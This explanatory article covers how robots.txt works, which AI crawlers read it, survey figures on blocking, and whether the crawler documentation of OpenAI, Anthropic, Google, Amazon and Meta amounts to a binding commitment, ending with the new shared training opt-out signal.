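# Are robots.txt opt-outs binding on AI companies?

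## How robots.txt works and which AI crawlers read it

Robots.txt is a plain text file that a website's owner places at the root of the site to tell crawlers which pages they may request. Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages automatically and at scale. Search engines have long used them to build their indexes. AI companies now use them too, to gather text for training models and to find pages that a chatbot can draw on in its answers. Site owners who object to either use have turned to robots.txt as their main way of opting out. The file cannot physically stop a crawler, and people dispute whether the instruction itself, the company's own published statements or a statute obliges the company behind the crawler to follow it. The answer depends a good deal on what the file can express.

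### From a mailing list to an internet standard

In 1993 and 1994 some crawlers swamped web servers with rapid requests or repeatedly fetched the same files. Others got stuck in endless trees of virtual pages or triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting votes. Martijn Koster, then at the British software company Nexor, proposed a remedy, and on 30 June 1994 a majority of the robot authors on a mailing list agreed on a version of it. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) states that no standards body backed the agreement, that it was "not enforced by anybody", and that there was no guarantee every robot would use it. Three days later Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, told a wider list that most robots in operation already used the method or had "promised support soon". The file therefore relied from the start on voluntary compliance by the people who ran crawlers.

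*Crawlers, adversaries and exclusions*, a paper for a 2024 workshop on AI crawling, attributes the success of robots.txt partly to a shared interest, since websites wanted the traffic that search engines sent them. It describes the relationship between websites and AI training crawlers as quite different. In their summary of the workshop, *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*, Nottingham and Krishnan (2026) record that some participants saw AI as hostile to publishers because it can take traffic away from them.

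For 25 years the convention had no official text, and developers interpreted it somewhat differently. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) announced a draft standard that the company had prepared with Koster and others. About half a billion websites relied on the file at the time. The draft kept the 1994 rules and addressed the cases they had left open, such as what a crawler should do when a server fails. In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued the finished version as RFC 9309, written by Koster and three Google employees.

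### What a crawler does with the file

A crawler that follows the standard first requests the file /robots.txt from the top level of the host it is going to crawl. The file covers only that host, so rules at example.com do not apply to shop.example.com, which needs its own file (Rijo 2026, *Explaining robots.txt*, citing Google's documentation).

Each group of rules begins with one or more User-agent lines, each containing a product token that identifies a particular crawler. The organisations that run crawlers choose these tokens; OpenAI's training crawler uses GPTBot. Allow and Disallow lines follow, each with a path. The crawler looks for its own token, ignoring case, and merges all groups that contain it. If no group does, the crawler follows the wildcard group, marked with an asterisk, which covers every crawler not named in the file. If there is no wildcard group either, the crawler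 may fetch anything.

Once the crawler finds its group, it compares the page's address with each path in the group, starting from the first character. The rule with the longest matching path applies, regardless of the order of the lines. If an Allow line and a Disallow line match equally well, the Allow line should apply. A page that matches no line is open. The 1994 format had only Disallow lines, so an owner could close a folder to a robot but could not reopen part of it.

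If a server answers a request for robots.txt with an error code in the 400s, such as 404 for a missing file, the crawler may fetch anything on the site. If the code is in the 500s, which indicates a server fault, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. If the fault lasts a long time (the standard gives 30 days as an example), the crawler may start treating the file as missing or keep using an old copy. When the server is working normally, a crawler should not rely on a stored copy for more than 24 hours, so one that follows the standard may still apply the old rules for a day after an owner adds an opt-out.

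Some servers refuse requests for robots.txt itself, returning a 401 or 403 code. Under the rule for the 400s, a crawler that follows the standard treats such a site as having no restrictions. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), a census of 10,000 leading websites, at first counted 715 such sites as closed to every AI crawler. A correction four days later removed them, and the share of sites recorded as blocking GPTBot fell from 25.2% to 16.8%. These servers may well refuse the crawler every other page too, but that block doesn't come from robots.txt.

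The standard uses terms such as MUST and SHOULD NOT to define what counts as following the protocol, but these terms don't oblige anyone to follow it. In *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, Koster, Illyes and colleagues describe the rules as ones that crawlers "are requested to honor" and add, "These rules are not a form of access authorization." For owners who need to keep visitors out, they recommend a security measure such as a password. This is access control, a technical barrier that works even on visitors who don't cooperate. They also warn that listing a path in robots.txt makes it public, so an owner who lists a private folder reveals its location.

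### A worked example

Suppose a publisher wants to keep its articles out of OpenAI's training data and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. It is happy for anyone to use its press releases, and it has a folder of drafts that it would rather no crawler visited. It might write this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
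```

GPTBot follows the group of rules that names it. The path "/" matches every page on the site, but "/press/" is a longer match for a press release, so GPTBot may fetch only the press folder. Calvano's *AI Bots and Robots.txt* reproduces part of a real file that follows the same pattern. In it, the video site Vimeo closes the whole site to GPTBot and then reopens a handful of folders, including its blog and product pages.

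OAI-SearchBot, the crawler behind ChatGPT's search features, is allowed to fetch everything, including the drafts, which the publisher probably did not intend. A crawler that finds a group with its own name ignores the wildcard group, so the publisher would have to repeat the line about drafts under OAI-SearchBot.

ClaudeBot, which collects training data for Anthropic, has no group of its own and falls under the wildcard, so it may fetch the entire site except the drafts. The publisher has opted out of training by only one company, because a robots.txt group applies only to the crawlers it names. On 30 October 2026, Google said in its *Changelog* that it intends to support a shared training signal, a single group that would address every participating AI company. OpenAI announced the same plan that day, according to Search Engine World. Until OpenAI's support goes live, the GPTBot group remains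 the way to opt out of its training.

### The kinds of AI crawler

The publisher in the example can treat search and training differently only because OpenAI gives each its own token. Several other large operators do something similar. The table draws on the classification in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) and on Google's documentation of its fetchers.

| Operator | Training | Search | Requests made for a user |
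|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Google | Google-Extended (fetches nothing) | Googlebot | Google-Agent, Google-NotebookLM |
| Perplexity | – | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | – | Meta-ExternalFetcher |
| Common Crawl | CCBot | – | – |

Training crawlers collect pages that a company may use to train its models. CCBot is a special case because its operator, the nonprofit Common Crawl Foundation, trains no models itself but provides archives that many AI developers use.

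Search crawlers build the index that search engines and AI search products use to answer queries. OpenAI warns that a site that opts out of its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, although it may still appear as a navigational link.

User-triggered fetchers request a page because a person's question or task called for it, and robots.txt has much less influence on them. OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, and Google says its own user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules". Both give the reason that a user asked for the page. The convention's 1994 text gives them some support, because it defined a robot as a program that traverses many pages by following links, and a program that opens one page at a person's request does not do that. But the 2022 standard defines crawlers more broadly, as "automated clients",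 and some newer fetchers look less and less like a person opening a page. Google-Agent, for instance, serves AI agents that navigate the web and carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

Google-Extended, by contrast, is a token with no crawler of its own, so it never appears in a server's logs. Googlebot and Google's other crawlers fetch the pages as usual, and Google then reads the Google-Extended group to decide what it may do with the copies. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's documentation, which describes this use of the token as "in a control capacity". The token governs whether Google may use the pages to train future Gemini models and for grounding in the Gemini app and Google's cloud service for developers. Grounding means retrieving web pages when a question is asked so that the model can draw on them. The token does not affect whether or where a site appears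 in Google Search.

### Permission to fetch and permission to use

Google-Extended shows how far AI companies have stretched robots.txt beyond its original purpose. The standard lets a site say which pages crawlers may request, but not what may be done with the copies afterwards. *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reports that Gary Illyes of Google, one of the standard's four authors, made this point in October 2026, saying that robots.txt covers crawling and not how anyone uses the content.

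Even before AI crawlers, blocking a crawler did not always keep a page out of search results. As Rijo notes, Google can list a page that robots.txt closes to Googlebot, without crawling it, because Google may learn its address from links on other sites.

The gap matters more with AI because one copy of a page can be used for several purposes. Nottingham and Krishnan describe two common patterns: a company that runs a search engine also trains models on the pages it has crawled, or a company trains on pages that another organisation collected. In both cases, a rule about fetching is a clumsy way to express a preference about use. A site owner who blocks a crawler to avoid training may also disappear from search, and allowing the crawler for search does not indicate whether the owner accepts training.

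The companies have dealt with this by giving the old syntax a second meaning. Under the standard, a Disallow line for GPTBot means that one crawler should not request certain pages. According to OpenAI's documentation, the line also "indicates a site's content should not be used in training generative AI foundation models". The second meaning matters because OpenAI states that where a site admits both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, it may crawl once and use the results for both purposes. In the publisher's file above, this could happen with the press releases. Only OAI-SearchBot may fetch the articles, and the instruction not to train on them comes from OpenAI's own account of what disallowing GPTBot means. Google-Extended makes no requests of its own for the standard to regulate, so the meaning of its group depends entirely on Google's documentation.

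### How many sites address AI crawlers

OpenAI published its page on GPTBot on 7 August 2023, according to the trade news site PPC Land, giving site owners a named OpenAI crawler to refuse for the first time. Google added Google-Extended on 28 September. Using the HTTP Archive's monthly crawl of millions of sites, Calvano found GPTBot in no robots.txt files before August 2023, in almost 125,000 by the end of that month and in 578,000 by November. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the sources of AI training data, audited 14,000 web domains in "Consent in Crisis". According to Rijo's summary, the audit found that between April 2023 and April 2024 site owners used robots.txt to restrict about 5% of the text in three major training collections, and more than a quarter of the text from the most important domains.

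Later surveys report very different figures, mostly because they cover different sites. In the broadest, Calvano's for July 2025, some 12.2 million sites, 94% of those in the archive, served a robots.txt file, and almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular had rules for GPTBot. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found that 60.0% of 3,179 news sites with a good reputation for accuracy had robots.txt files that closed the whole site to at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in archived files from September 2023. Among 493 sites known for misinformation, the share was 9.1%.

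The 2026 counts show the same spread. AnswerIndex could read the robots.txt files of 6,368 of its 10,000 leading sites on 25 November, and 17.8% of them blocked CCBot, 16.8% GPTBot and 6.7% OAI-SearchBot. In these surveys, a "block" is only a Disallow rule, which a crawler could ignore. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker from the news industry's technical standards body, covers about 500 publishers. Of these, 38.1% block GPTBot, 29.9% Google-Extended and 20.0% OAI-SearchBot, while just over half block no AI crawler. Young software companies, whose websites exist to attract attention, block the least in these surveys. Mehri and colleagues randomly sampled 600 startups backed by the investor Y Combinator and got usable answers from 569 on 7 October 2026. Only 3.2% blocked a training crawler, and 0.5% a search crawler.

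In all three 2026 surveys, site owners refuse training crawlers more often than search crawlers. At least some owners want to make this distinction, which the companies built into their tokens.

The level of refusal is harder to determine, partly because some surveys count mentions and others count refusals. In the startup sample, 98 files mentioned GPTBot but only 11 blocked it. Calvano's 21% also counts mentions, so the share of popular sites that refused GPTBot in July 2025 must have been lower. Yet Rijo cites a count by the firm Originality.ai that found 35.7% of the top 1,000 sites blocking GPTBot a year earlier. Both figures can hardly be right about the same thousand sites, so it would be unwise to infer a trend from them.

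Not every line in a robots.txt file records a decision by the site's owner. Calvano suspects that platforms such as Squarespace and Cloudflare add AI crawlers to their customers' files automatically, and Cloudflare said in September 2025 that more than 3.8 million domains used its managed robots.txt service. Although some of those customers will have chosen the setting with care, others may not know what their file contains.

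## What AI companies say their crawlers do, and whether it is a promise

A robots.txt line about GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, matters only if OpenAI acts on it. Site owners can check their server logs to see whether GPTBot still requests pages, but they cannot see what OpenAI does with copies it already holds or gets from someone else. For that, they depend on the help pages where AI companies describe their crawlers. The pages of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta read like technical documentation and never use the word "promise", but they may still commit the companies to something, depending on what kind of statements they contain.

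### Four kinds of statement

Suppose a company truthfully writes on its website in March, "Our crawler skips pages that robots.txt disallows." In June the company changes its software and the crawler starts fetching those pages, but the statement stays on the website. Whether the company has done anything wrong depends on how one interprets the statement.

If the company's statement only describes its practice at the time, it only had to be true when the company wrote it. It was true then, but by June it is out of date.

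A statement of intention is true if the speaker really had the intention. In a position paper for a workshop on AI crawling, OpenAI (2024) described Media Manager, a tool that would let creators choose which of their works to include in or exclude from AI training. "Our goal is to have the tool in place by 2025," the company wrote. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (Tsai, 2025) relays a TechCrunch report that the tool had still not appeared seven months after OpenAI announced it. The missed date does not make the statement false, because a company can sincerely hold a goal and miss it. A former employee's recollection in the same report, "I don't think it was a priority," casts more doubt on whether OpenAI held the goal sincerely.

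A representation is a statement of fact about what one does, made where others may rely on it. It can use the same words as a plain description, but the speaker has reason to know that readers will base decisions on it. It must be accurate and not misleading when a reader acts on it. On this reading, the imaginary company is at fault from June until it corrects the page, because owners may rely on the sentence when deciding whether robots.txt is enough protection. Google corrected a real but minor error of this kind in April 2025. According to its changelog, its description of the Googlebot-News token had "mistakenly stated" that rules addressed to the token would affect the News tab in Google's results. An owner who had used the token to stay out of that tab had relied on a false statement, even though Google had made no promise.

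If the company promised to go on skipping disallowed pages, however, it breaks its word in June even if it corrects its own page the same day. Open Casebook's *Introduction* reproduces the standard definition of a promise from section 2 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American contract law. A person makes a promise by showing an intention to act, or not to act, in a specified way, so as to "justify a promisee in understanding that a commitment has been made". The promisee is the person the speaker is addressing. A commitment is a statement that gives its audience good reason to think the speaker has bound itself to act in a certain way.

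This test depends on what the audience may reasonably conclude, so a speaker can make a promise without using the word. Under section 21, in Open Casebook's *Formation*, the speaker need not intend the promise to be legally binding, though a clear signal that it should have no legal effect may prevent a contract. The Restatement uses "contract" only for promises that the law will enforce or recognise as a duty, and whether the law would do so for statements about crawlers is a separate question.

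The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has given the best-known account of why such statements can morally oblige the speaker. *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) argues that breaking a promise belongs to a wider family of wrongs involving the expectations people lead others to form. In one example, a man who owns a spear and a stranger who owns a boomerang stand on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's weapon at his feet. Each leads the other to expect an exchange. If the first man gets his spear back but keeps the boomerang, he has wronged the stranger, even though the two share no custom of promising.

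Scanlon distinguishes several duties. Someone who has led another person to rely on an expectation, even carelessly, must take reasonable steps to prevent the resulting loss, and a timely warning is often enough. The duty is stricter if the speaker raised the expectation on purpose, knowing that the other person wanted assurance and intending to give it, and if both sides understood all this. The speaker must then do what they led the other person to expect, unless that person releases them or they have some special justification. The English jurist Frederick Pollock put a similar idea in legal terms, in a passage quoted in Open Casebook's *The Bargain*. He wrote that a promise binds because the speaker has "so expressed himself as to entitle the other party to rely" on what he will do.

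Under the weaker duty, a company that edits its crawler page may change its practice if it tells site owners early enough, but under the stricter duty, telling them is not enough by itself to allow the change.

### The companies' wording

OpenAI's main statement on training is that disallowing GPTBot "indicates" that nobody should use a site's content to train generative AI foundation models. This explains what the site's rule means but not what OpenAI will do about it, so the statement would still be true if OpenAI understood the rule and trained on the pages anyway. The reasonable reading is that OpenAI intends to follow the rule, since a company otherwise has little reason to publish the meaning of a signal addressed to itself, but readers have to infer that intention.

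OpenAI describes its own conduct more directly on other subjects. It says that sites that opt out of its search crawler "will not be shown" in ChatGPT search answers, and that it does not train foundation models on data from OAI-AdsBot, a program that checks web pages submitted as advertisements. It is even more direct in its guidance for advertisers, where it writes that its crawlers "respect these rules" and that if robots.txt disallows access, "crawling will stop immediately". However, the guidance is meant to help advertisers let the crawlers in, so that last statement is mainly troubleshooting advice, and it covers only the fetching of pages.

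Anthropic's help page is firmer in some places than in others. A site that restricts ClaudeBot "signals" that Anthropic should exclude the site's "future materials" from training datasets. This wording is close to OpenAI's, and the word "future" leaves out anything already collected. In a list of principles, the company writes that its bots "respect" signals not to crawl "by honoring industry standard directives in robots.txt". It adds that it will not try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors.

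The strongest language is in a passage about the shared training signal, which Anthropic began to recognise on 30 October 2026. Anthropic writes "We will honor" the new signal and calls the announcement "a continued commitment to respecting robot.txt where ClaudeBot is explicitly named". The word "continued" implies that Anthropic had already committed itself to its existing practice, so it could hardly argue that "respect" only described how its software happened to work. The company does leave itself some room, since it is introducing support for the signal gradually and says the way it reads and applies the settings "may change too". Google recorded only an "intention" to support the signal that day.

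Anthropic also makes no exception for requests that come from users. It writes that disabling Claude-User "prevents our system from retrieving your content in response to a user query". The page does not cover Claude-Agent, the name for the browsers that Anthropic hosts so that Claude can carry out tasks for people. Anthropic covers those elsewhere.

Google says in its overview that its common crawlers, such as Googlebot, "always respect robots.txt rules for automatic crawls". It has kept the word "always" through some rewriting. An earlier English version of its crawler list had "always obey", and the Thai version, which has a later description of Google-Extended, still has an equivalent. On a general page about crawling that it added in March 2026, Google extends the assurance from fetching to use, which the robots.txt standard does not cover. It says its standard crawlers "always respect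 websites' choices about how their content is accessed and used", and that it continues to respect those choices when it reuses data from an earlier crawl.

Much then depends on which crawlers count as common or standard. Google's second list covers special-case crawlers, which work under an agreement between the site and a Google product. AdsBot, for instance, ignores the wildcard group with the ad publisher's permission. A third list covers user-triggered fetchers, which generally ignore robots.txt. According to Google's changelog, on 23 November 2026 the company moved a client called APIs-Google from the special-case list to the user-triggered one. It also documented a dozen other crawlers and fetchers for the first time, explaining that these "are not new". The programs' behavior had apparently not changed, but until then site owners could not have learned from the lists which assurance,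 if any, applied to these programs.

Amazon states that automated crawling by its listed agents "respects the Robots Exclusion Protocol", the formal name for the robots.txt standard. It also gives the most technical detail, and some of the detail sits badly with the verb:

- Amazon's crawlers may use a stored copy of robots.txt up to 30 days old, although the company tells owners to expect changes to take effect in about 24 hours. The standard's normal limit for a stored copy is 24 hours.
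- If they cannot fetch the file, they behave as if it did not exist. The standard tells a crawler to treat the whole site as closed when the server is at fault.
- If a file does not mention Amzn-SearchBot but allows other search crawlers, Amzn-SearchBot follows the rules for those crawlers. Under the standard it would follow the wildcard group, so an owner who closed the site to everyone except Googlebot could find Amazon's search crawler inside.

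A site owner who reads the whole page learns all this and can hardly complain of being misled, though someone who stops reading at the word "respects" may expect more than Amazon has offered.

On its crawler page, Meta says that site owners can use robots.txt to specify how they "would prefer" its crawlers to interact with their sites. It then tells owners to add a Disallow line "in order to block these crawlers", which implies that the line works. The page doesn't use the word "respect" or "honor". In 2024 a Meta spokesperson used much more definite wording than "would prefer", telling Fortune that the company had updated its guidance on how publishers could best "exclude their domains" from its AI crawlers.

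The table sets the main wording side by side. "None" means that the company gives none on the page in question.

| Company and subject | Key wording | Whose conduct it describes | Exceptions | Revision and notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training | Disallowing GPTBot "indicates" | The site's | For ChatGPT-User, rules "may not apply" | No stated right to revise; RSS feed for updates | None |
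| OpenAI, advice to advertisers | Crawlers "respect"; crawling "will stop" | OpenAI's | None | None | None |
| Anthropic, its own bots | Bots "respect"; "we follow that rule" | Anthropic's | Claude-Agent, covered on another page | Form for notice of "substantial changes" | Email address if crawlers "aren't working as described" |
| Anthropic, shared training signal | "We will honor" | Anthropic's | A rule naming ClaudeBot takes priority | Reading of the settings "may change too"; same form | Same address |
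| Google, common crawlers | "Always respect" | Google's | Special-case crawlers; user-triggered fetchers | No stated right to revise; dated changelog with a feed | None |
| Amazon, automated crawling | "Respects" | Amazon's | Amzn-User "may not follow all" directives | No stated right to revise; date of last change | Email address for questions |
| Meta, its listed crawlers | How owners "would prefer" crawlers to act | The site owner's wishes | Meta-ExternalFetcher "may bypass" the file; FacebookExternalHit "might" for security checks | None | Email address for questions or concerns |

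The last column has the least in it. If a crawler ignores an owner's rule, the most the owner can do is write to an email address, and none of the companies promises to delete the pages or keep them out of a model. Anthropic does at least invite owners to report crawlers that are not working as described, and so treats its description as a standard the crawlers should meet.

### OpenAI's revision of December 2025

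OpenAI has already taken back an assurance about its crawlers. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Updates Its ChatGPT Crawler* (2025) reported on 9 December that the company had rewritten parts of its crawler page. Pieter Serraris, a digital marketing consultant, had spotted the changes and posted about them on LinkedIn.

In the old version, OpenAI used the phrase "the following robots.txt tags" to cover three agents: GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. In the new version, OpenAI replaced that phrase with "OAI-SearchBot and GPTBot robots.txt tags". ChatGPT-User is still on the page, but OpenAI now adds, "Because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply." OpenAI also added the sentence about using one crawl for both search and training.

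The old phrase listed ChatGPT-User among the things a webmaster could control through robots.txt, but did not state outright that it would obey a Disallow line. People naturally concluded that it would. Euronews (2024) reported that OpenAI had published code that websites could use to block three types of bot, including ChatGPT-User. Serraris compared the two versions and likewise concluded that the fetcher would "no longer comply".

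OpenAI says only that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, although PPC Land reported that it "will ignore" them. The rules may therefore apply sometimes, and a site owner has no way of knowing when, which makes planning harder than a plain refusal would. The wording is not a promise, because it leaves compliance entirely to OpenAI's choice; American contract lawyers call a promise on those terms illusory. With the new wording, OpenAI withdrew whatever assurance the old list gave about ChatGPT-User.

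Known Agents' *What is ChatGPT-User?*, an entry in a directory of crawlers and AI agents, still lists the fetcher as expected to follow robots.txt, even though OpenAI has dropped the wording that supported that expectation. In August 2026, *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reported new data showing that the fetcher was reaching sites that had disallowed it. A site owner who added a ChatGPT-User group to robots.txt in 2024 because of OpenAI's old page probably still has it, and nothing in the file shows that the page no longer supports it. OpenAI now offers an RSS feed of changes to the page, but it seems to have added the feed only after the revision, since a slightly earlier copy has the new wording and doesn't mention the feed.

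Meta has widened an exception even more quietly. In 2024 Meta wrote that Meta-ExternalFetcher fetched individual links for users and that, because a user had initiated the fetch, it "may bypass robots.txt rules". Meta's current page keeps the bypass but adds another use for the fetcher, "evaluating and improving agentic AI capabilities", meaning AI systems' ability to carry out tasks such as navigating websites. The original reason for the exception fits this use poorly, because improving a company's AI is a different purpose from opening a link that someone asked for.

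### The argument that a crawler page is a commitment

No company calls its crawler page a contract. The argument that it is nonetheless a commitment rests on the way the companies use the page, and runs as follows:

1. The company addresses the page to site owners.
2. On the page it tells them what to do if they want a certain result.
3. Site owners do it, as the company knows they will.
4. A company that invites people to act in this way, and knows that they do, gives them good reason to think it has bound itself to deliver the result.
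5. The company has therefore made a commitment to site owners.

**AI companies write their crawler pages for site and content owners.** Anthropic uses the term "site owners" in the title of its help page on blocking its crawler. OpenAI writes for "webmasters", and Meta for "site managers and content owners". In December 2023 the digital rights group EFF, which considers scraping for AI training lawful, also described the OpenAI and Google pages as guidance for website owners who did not want the companies to use their content.

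In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), the English Court of Appeal held that an offer to the whole world can bind the advertiser towards each person who meets its conditions. The company had advertised a £100 reward to anyone who used its inhaler as directed and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill did both and claimed the money. The court rejected the company's argument that it had made no agreement with her or anyone else. An AI company could make a similar argument, that millions of people own websites and it was speaking to nobody in particular. American courts have used reasoning related to the court's in *Carlill* to place one-way obligations on institutions such as employers and schools.

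A crawler's operator has, if anything, a closer connection to a site owner than an advertiser has to a newspaper reader. Each time the crawler reads a robots.txt file, the company receives that owner's answer, listed under the crawler's product token. The company may never learn the owner's name, but it knows which sites have taken up its invitation to use robots.txt.

A commitment to site owners benefits creators only indirectly, if at all, when their work appears on sites they do not control. A photographer whose pictures appear on a magazine's website, for example, benefits if the magazine opts out, but cannot edit the magazine's robots.txt file. OpenAI's position paper calls robots.txt "an incomplete solution" because many creators do not control the sites that carry their work.

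Most of the key verbs in the companies' statements are in the present tense, as when they say that crawlers "respect" rules or that disallowing GPTBot "indicates" something. These sentences could be read as describing how the software works today without implying anything about how it will work in the future.

A statement in the present tense can also cover future conduct, because people routinely use that tense for standing arrangements. When a railway timetable states that a train leaves at 8:15, passengers understand that it applies to later days too. The crawler pages work the same way wherever they give instructions. Anthropic prints the lines to copy under the words "To block a Bot from your entire website, add this". That instruction would be useless if it described only the moment of writing, since it concerns what happens after the reader follows it. Google indicates this more directly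 by using the word "always".

OpenAI's sentence about GPTBot is a harder case because it contains no statement about OpenAI. The company's other statements partly make up for this. When it introduced GPTBot, a spokesperson told VentureBeat that "we provide instructions on how to disallow our collection bot from accessing a site". Providing those instructions implies that the bot will follow them, and the guidance for advertisers confirms this. Site owners therefore have good reason to expect that GPTBot will not fetch disallowed pages.

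Site owners have weaker grounds for expecting OpenAI not to train on those pages. OpenAI could get the same text from another organisation's archive, and VentureBeat noted at the time that blocking GPTBot might not keep content out of training data altogether. On training, owners can rely only on the phrase "should not be used". It covers the content however OpenAI obtained it, so it is broader than an assurance about one crawler. But it is also less definite, because it states what the site wants without committing OpenAI to comply.

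The crawler names in robots.txt files are good evidence that site owners act on AI companies' crawler documentation. GPTBot has no meaning other than as OpenAI's token, so anyone who writes it into a robots.txt file has followed OpenAI's documentation, directly or through someone else's instructions. Calvano found that the first GPTBot rules and the first articles explaining how to block the crawler appeared at about the same time, shortly after OpenAI documented it. By September 2026, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, about 13% of 668,523 sites in an HTTP Archive sample had rules for AI crawlers.

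These figures overstate how much owners deliberately rely on the pages, because hosting platforms add some of the lines without asking them. A sceptic could add that owners lose nothing by relying on the pages. Typing two lines takes a minute, and an owner who completely distrusted OpenAI might still type them in case they work.

The main risk of trusting a Disallow line to keep a crawler out is that site owners have less reason to use other protections, such as paying for a service that blocks the crawler at the network or putting articles behind a login. Anthropic steers owners towards robots.txt by warning that blocking its IP addresses "may not work correctly or persistently guarantee an opt-out", because its crawler could then no longer read the file. The technical reason is sound enough, but by advising owners to make a request rather than put up a barrier, Anthropic has taken on some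 responsibility for whether the request is honoured. In Scanlon's terms, Anthropic knows that owners want to be assured and is trying to assure them.

**Is that enough to bind the company?** The companies' best argument, stronger than any about grammar or audience, is that they know how to write a binding document when they want one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Sites Terms*, which apply to people who build websites with ChatGPT, state that they "form an agreement between you and OpenAI OpCo, LLC". OpenAI's crawler page has no such sentence, so a reader might reasonably infer that the company did not mean to enter into an agreement there. The smoke ball company had also advertised that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity, and no AI company has put down anything comparable.

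This reply is a strong argument against the claim that a crawler page is a contract, but a weaker one against the claim that the page contains a commitment, because the Restatement's definition does not require an intention to be legally bound. None of the five crawler pages has a disclaimer telling owners not to rely on it, and one would be odd when so much of the text is instructions.

### When the company edits the page

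The remaining objection is that readers have no reason to think these pages bind the companies, since they know all five can rewrite theirs at any time.

A company can be free to change its crawler policy and still have a duty to follow the current one until it does. Similarly, a railway is free to publish new times next year, but passengers can fairly complain if a train leaves ten minutes before the time in the current timetable. An assurance that the company can edit therefore still has some value. While it stands, the company should act on it, and a website owner can point to it if the company does not.

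A company's statement about its crawlers is worth much less as a basis for long-term decisions, and robots.txt files tend to be long-term decisions because a site owner typically writes the rules once and leaves them. If the company later changes what a rule means, the owner will keep relying on the old meaning unless someone points out the change. Scanlon's weaker duty would require the company to give a warning that has a reasonable chance of reaching the owner before the loss occurs.

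By that measure, the companies differ considerably. Google's changelog gives the date of each major update, what the company changed and why, and owners can subscribe to it. Anthropic will notify anyone who fills in a form, but only of "substantial changes", and it decides which changes qualify. Amazon gives the date of its last edit but not what it changed. Meta offers no notice on its page, and in 2024 Fortune had to use the Internet Archive's version history to work out that the company had disclosed its new AI crawler in late July. Even the better arrangements notify only owners who sign up. Since every operator's crawler visits these sites, a company could in principle find the robots.txt files that name its token and contact the sites' owners, but none of the five promises to do this.

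A company's freedom to revise its crawler page can help site owners, because it lets the company clarify vague wording. Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation* reports that Google rewrote its description of Google-Extended in April 2025 after feedback from publishers. The old description said owners could use the token to manage whether their sites "help improve" certain Gemini products, a phrase that could cover many uses. The new one names two uses, training future Gemini models and grounding.

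Changing an assurance is hardest to defend when the company applies the change to pages it has already collected. Suppose a site owner disallows a training crawler in 2025 and the company drops its assurance in 2027. The owner then knows what to expect of crawls from 2027 on, but has not thereby agreed to training on pages from the previous two years, when the company was still inviting people to opt out. If the company had kept copies from those years for another purpose, such as search, and then trained on them, it would be breaking the assurance the owner relied on when leaving the site open. None of the five companies addresses this case, although Google comes nearest by stating that it continues to respect sites' choices when it reuses data.

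The argument is therefore stronger for some companies than for others. Anthropic has made a commitment on any ordinary reading, since it uses that word, explains which rule prevails and asks people to report failures. It has reserved the right to change how it reads the shared signal, but not how it reads rules that name ClaudeBot. Google's "always respect" comes close to a promise for the crawlers on its common list, as does Amazon's "respects" when read with the small print. OpenAI has represented that GPTBot stays out of disallowed pages, but has only hinted that it will not train on their content. Meta has committed itself least, because site owners must infer nearly everything from its instructions for blocking its crawlers. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta have all told site owners that programs fetching pages at a user's request may disregard robots.txt. Only Anthropic has given owners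 reason to expect that a Disallow line will stop its fetcher.

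## Shared opt-out signals and what adopting one commits a company to

Until now, an owner who wanted to keep a site out of AI training has had to find out which companies train models, learn each one's product token and write a group of rules for it. New crawlers keep appearing, so a file that nobody updates soon has gaps. Kessler (2026) observes in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* that companies that supply web data could point to those gaps. A shared signal would replace the separate rules with one statement to every company that chooses to read it, including those the owner has never heard of.

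On 30 October 2026, an Anthropic engineer wrote up an opt-out signal, and Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all backed it the same day. A site that uses the signal makes a different request than it would with an ordinary Disallow line.

### Asking about use instead of access

A site owner can use a Disallow line to ask GPTBot not to request a page, and a preference signal to tell companies how the owner wants them to use the page once they have it. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) calls this a "two-stage arrangement", in which Allow and Disallow lines cover acquiring a page and a separate rule covers using it.

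A shared signal lets an owner offer a page for search and refuse it for training, even when the same crawler collects pages for both. But a training crawler that respects the signal still requests the page, as Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, so the owner still pays to serve it. The owner also can no longer check compliance from server logs, which record requests for pages but not what a company does with them afterwards.

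### The working group's two drafts

The IETF set up its AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group nearly two years ago to write standards for such signals. The group has adopted two drafts, which means its participants reached rough consensus on pursuing them, according to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026) by Alissa Cooper, director of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. Neither draft is a standard yet.

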